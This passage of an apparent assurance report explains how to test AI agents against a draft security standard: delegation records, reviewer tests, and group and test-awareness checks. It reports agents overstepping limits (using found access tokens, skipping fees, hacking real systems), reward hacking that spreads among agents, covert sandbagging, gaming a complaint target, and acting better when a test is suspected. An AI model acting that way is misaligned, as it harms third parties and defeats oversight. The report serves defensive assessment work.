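| 1, shop | Manager M-17 instructs assistant A-1 | Starts chain K-88 | Medium boxes, today, at most 900 euros |
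| 2, shop | A-1 instructs purchasing agent P-3, for M-17 | K-88, follows record 1 | Large boxes, approved suppliers, at most 900 euros |
| 3, shop and supplier | P-3 orders from sales agent S-9, for M-17 | K-88, follows record 2 | One order of 500 large boxes, at most 800 euros |
| 4, supplier | S-9 charges the shop's account, for order K-88 | K-88, follows record 3 | None passed on |

An investigator can follow the links from the charge back to the manager and see that the assistant changed "medium" to "large". If the records didn't include the instruction given at each handover, the links would only lead to the manager, who might get the blame. Each record also needs the time, the authorisation decision and the policy version it was based on, the outcome, and the writer's signature.

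The April draft covers most of this at Level 2. Records must contain the initiating user, the delegation scope, the decision and the tool parameters (9.4.5), and a chain identifier must connect the actions (9.4.2). The software must protect the user's identity and permissions against alteration and pass them along to every later call (9.6.2). It must also check the agent's own permissions and the user's separately (9.6.6):

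allowed actions = what the agent may do ∩ what the person delegated

For example, the purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to 5,000 euros on an order, but the manager delegated authority to spend only 900. An order for 1,200 euros must therefore fail. If the software checked only the agent's limit, any employee could use the agent to spend money they have no authority to spend.

These requirements are much weaker at the border between the two companies. The shop can't make the supplier's software respect the 900-euro limit, and an AISVS assessment of the shop doesn't examine the supplier. The supplier can't tell whether M-17 exists. The shop could sign the permission in record 3 so that the supplier can verify it, and could refer to the manager by a pseudonym that only the shop can link to a person. A contract would have to settle how quickly the shop identifies that person and how long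 both companies keep their records. If the supplier deletes its log after six months and the shop after two years, record 4, the last in the chain, disappears first.

An assessor can test the chain by picking charges at random from the supplier's records and asking the shop to name the person behind each. The sample should include scheduled jobs. Nobody requests these on the day they run, so the record should show who set up the schedule and which version of their instructions applied. The assessor should also try to raise the spending limit at a handover, remove the user's identity and reuse an old permission, and all three attempts should fail.

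For public websites like the police form, a company could have its agents add a signed label to every request, with the company's name and a run number. A website that received an odd request could then contact the company. Park mentions that the operator of a link-shortening service also reported Claude's use of it, even without a label. Labels wouldn't help with people who run agents maliciously, because they would leave the labels off.

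### Permitted steps towards the wrong goal

The assistant's mistake with the boxes is easy to see because the instruction changed. A mistake is harder to notice when an agent follows its instructions and every step is permitted. Suppose the shop tells an agent to reduce open complaints to below 50, and allows it to reply to customers, offer vouchers and close complaints. The agent closes 300 complaints that nobody has resolved. Every call passes the permission check, and an investigator would find a complete, properly signed log of 300 authorised actions.

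The April draft has a section on this problem, which it calls "technically authorized but unintended" actions. Besides the fixed rules in 9.7.1, it requires checks that the agent achieved the intended outcome (9.7.2) and caused no unintended side effects (9.7.3). If either check fails, it requires containment (9.7.4). These requirements are useful, but someone has to write the intention in a form software can check. If the shop writes it as "fewer than 50 open complaints", the outcome check passes. The software may not count closing a complaint as a side effect either, because that was the purpose of the task.

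NIST describes the same difficulty in testing AI models. Automatic grading has to capture what the evaluator intended and resist attempts to game it, which is particularly hard with agents.

Several of Anthropic's cases follow this pattern. Claude Mythos 5 opened a local government's property map, read a settings file, found working access tokens in it and sent requests to the server behind the map. A research agent opens pages, reads files and sends requests hundreds of times a day. In another case, the same model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A monitor that looks for failed tasks would count these as successes.

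Clearer instructions would help somewhat. Park reports that Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tests had specified the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Something similar happened in the summer, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. But ordinary users often give vague instructions, and a company can't rely on each of them to list what an agent must not do.

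The better remedy is to measure the outcome in a way the agent can't influence. The shop could phone ten of the customers whose complaints the agent closed and ask whether anyone solved their problem. If the agent had falsely closed 80% of the complaints, even three calls would almost certainly reveal it. For permission to use data, the agent's software could make the agent stop and ask whenever it meets a refusal, a fee or a missing tool.

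An assessor can test this by giving the agent tasks that it can't complete honestly. The test copy might contain a complaint that nobody can resolve, or a document behind a paywall on a dummy website. The agent passes if it reports the obstacle. If every task in the test suite is solvable, the agent has no reason to look for a workaround.

### When AI systems review AI agents

Someone still has to review the runs in which an agent got past an obstacle, and there may be far too many for people to read. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced models, observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

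This assumption can be far from true, as the company's own search shows. For the wider scan in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), software first searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would take more than 400 people a full year, and Anthropic had Claude read them instead.

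An automated reviewer can also act before any harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

The April draft sets no requirement for the quality of an automated reviewer. It also bars the AI model from making access decisions, but leaves unclear whether a second model that reviews the first may make them. A cautious reading would let an automated reviewer block an action or refer it to a person, but not release an action that needs human approval.

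The reviewer needs tests of its own:

| What to test | How |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Plant marked transcripts in every log source and count how many reach the reviewer |
| Hits and false alarms | Use planted violations and harmless look-alikes, with a result for each type |
| Independence from the agent | Check whether the reviewer misses the same things that the agent gets wrong |
| Resistance to manipulation | Put a harmless request for approval in the reviewed text and see whether the verdict changes |
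| Consequences | Follow rejected actions to see what they still affect |

Coverage of the transcripts comes first because it has already failed once. Anthropic used an agentic search to select the original 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set that also had internet access. The company found them only while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The reviewer never received the transcript of the fourth break-in, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed it.

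The wider scan found all four known break-ins again and no others as severe or worse. This is a weak test of the detection rate, because four out of four rules out only miss rates above 53% (by the same calculation as for 59 trials), and the scan's designers already knew about those break-ins. A random sample of the transcripts that the first stage did not flag wouldn't establish the detection rate either. If reviewers read 300 of them and found nothing, up to 1%, or about 4.7 million transcripts, could still contain an incident. Only planted cases can give a useful estimate of how many rare events the reviewer misses.

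Anthropic used Claude to check Claude, so the reviewer may not be independent and may share the agent's misunderstandings. For example, both may treat a fee on public data as only a technical obstacle. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so that 100 get through. If the reviewer instead shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the 1,000 cases, approves all of those, and catches 90% of the rest, 550 get through. A reviewer from another developer may share fewer misunderstandings with the agent, but many developers train on similar text, so the assessor should measure the overlap.

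*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Even an accurate reviewer may not be enough when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions told the agent not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent was counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

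In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and labelled it "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

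| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The models and the rule were the same in each column, so an assessor who tested gpt-4.1 without any teammates' cheats in view would find it fairly obedient. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view. The effect isn't universal, but a company can't know whether its model shows it until it tests the model in a group.

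An AI reviewer made less difference than one might expect. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code was still a working example of how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, 59 copied it, nearly all of them after seeing it labelled "rejected". A monitoring report would have shown that the reviewer was right 99% of the time.

Part of the effect doesn't depend on teammates. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. An assessor could have found this by testing a single agent with the live system's exact instructions. The cheating rate rose to over 90% only when agents saw a cheat that had been accepted.

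Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the others, though this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Vaid assigned agents to see a cheat or not. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread evidently depends a lot on the task.

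Programming problems with a faulty test are also an unusual setting, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used one model. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a company's refund agents would behave. Still, one clear case of agents behaving differently in a group is enough to show that testing them one at a time is unreliable.

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures with a shared knowledge base. After one agent found a hole in the proof checker, fake solutions spread across the remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. Some agents objected and filed complaints, but nobody monitored the complaint box. METR (2026) investigated a real attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents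 came across an unsanctioned message board and joined in. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

The April draft's controls for groups would probably not catch this. They prohibit agents from reading or changing one another's memory (9.8.3) and context (9.8.4), but these controls don't cover a shared file of finished work, which teams of agents need to cooperate. The requirement to detect unsafe group behaviour (9.8.2) would hardly help either, because an agent that reads another agent's accepted solution and submits something similar appears to be cooperating normally.

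Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and warning agents before the system accepts anything. In one experiment with an unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another, 82% of agents still cheated when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. Removing rejected work from the shared file might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

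The simplest group test for an assessor is to plant one accepted violation in the shared record of a test copy and compare the agents' behaviour with and without it. For the shop, the record could show an approved refund outside the 30-day limit. The assessor should also file a complaint through whatever channel the agents have and see whether a person answers.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests rely on an agent behaving the same way in the test as in live use. An older Anthropic study, *Agentic misalignment*, provides evidence against this. Researchers told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

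This can make a test result almost worthless. Suppose an agent recognises 98% of test cases and never takes a forbidden action in them, but takes one in 5% of the cases it considers real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it does, an assessor would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, while the live system took 50 forbidden actions in every 1,000 tasks. Even with enough trials to detect the 0.1% rate, the assessor would not discover the 5% rate.

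A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation and may then take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer, the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. UK AISI researchers were unsure when the agent in their own incident understood that its actions were real, according to Axios.

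However, Claude Mythos 5's beliefs about its situation don't fully explain its behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The drafts of AISVS and the European standards include no test for this problem, which is unlikely to go away on its own. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

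An assessor can reduce the uncertainty in three ways. The first is to vary how realistic the test looks, as Anthropic did with its transcript, and see whether the failure rate changes. If it rises from 0% to 4% as the cases become more realistic, the assessor should distrust the lower figure. The second is to build test cases from real tasks, replacing the outside services with dummies. The third is for the company to compare the test with live records on something easy to count, such as how often the agent reports an obstacle. If it reports 30% of obstacles in the test and 5% in live use, the test represents the live system poorly.

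Many of the controls in the earlier sections work whether or not the model recognises a test. Examples are a network rule that blocks form submissions and a gate that has sole access to the payment credentials. Tests of these controls remain good evidence as long as the agent can't change the controls. A model's ability to recognise tests causes the most trouble for claims about the model itself, such as that it refuses harmful requests or stops at obstacles. When a company can choose, it should base its claims on a control outside the model.

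### Standards written for agents

Several organisations have begun to write guidance for agents. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications names risks such as identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents, and links most of them to real incidents. An assessor can use it to check whether a test plan has left out a whole type of failure. It is a list of risks, though, so a system can't pass or fail it. Many entries, such as hijacked goals, poisoned memory and spoofed messages, also involve an attacker, and there was none in the Philadelphia case.

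The Agent Control Standard is closer to what an assessor needs. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project and would extend the project's guidance towards practical enforcement while agents run. That is the right time to intervene, since blocking a form before the agent sends it is better than reporting it 81 days later. But the software can enforce only rules that somebody has written, and even a careful list can easily omit the relevant one, as Anthropic's instructions show. A standard for enforcement therefore also needs a default for actions that no rule mentions, which should be to stop when the action affects outsiders.

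NIST's proposed control overlays for agents build on its general security catalogue, so they are best suited to familiar security problems, such as access rights and audit records. They could make delegation chains much easier to trace. In February 2026, NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. Identity standards are especially valuable between companies, because neither can impose its own format on the other. They do little to show whether a permitted action served the right goal.

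Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the first version of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, set checkpoints that require human approval, test agents and control which services they can reach, and inform and train users. It leaves the thresholds to each organisation. Its emphasis on limits set in advance is sound, because such limits still work when nobody is watching and when the agent recognises a test. Restricting an agent to approved services would have kept Claude off the police website, but would also have ruled out a test on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand whether the test justified letting an agent write to strangers' websites.
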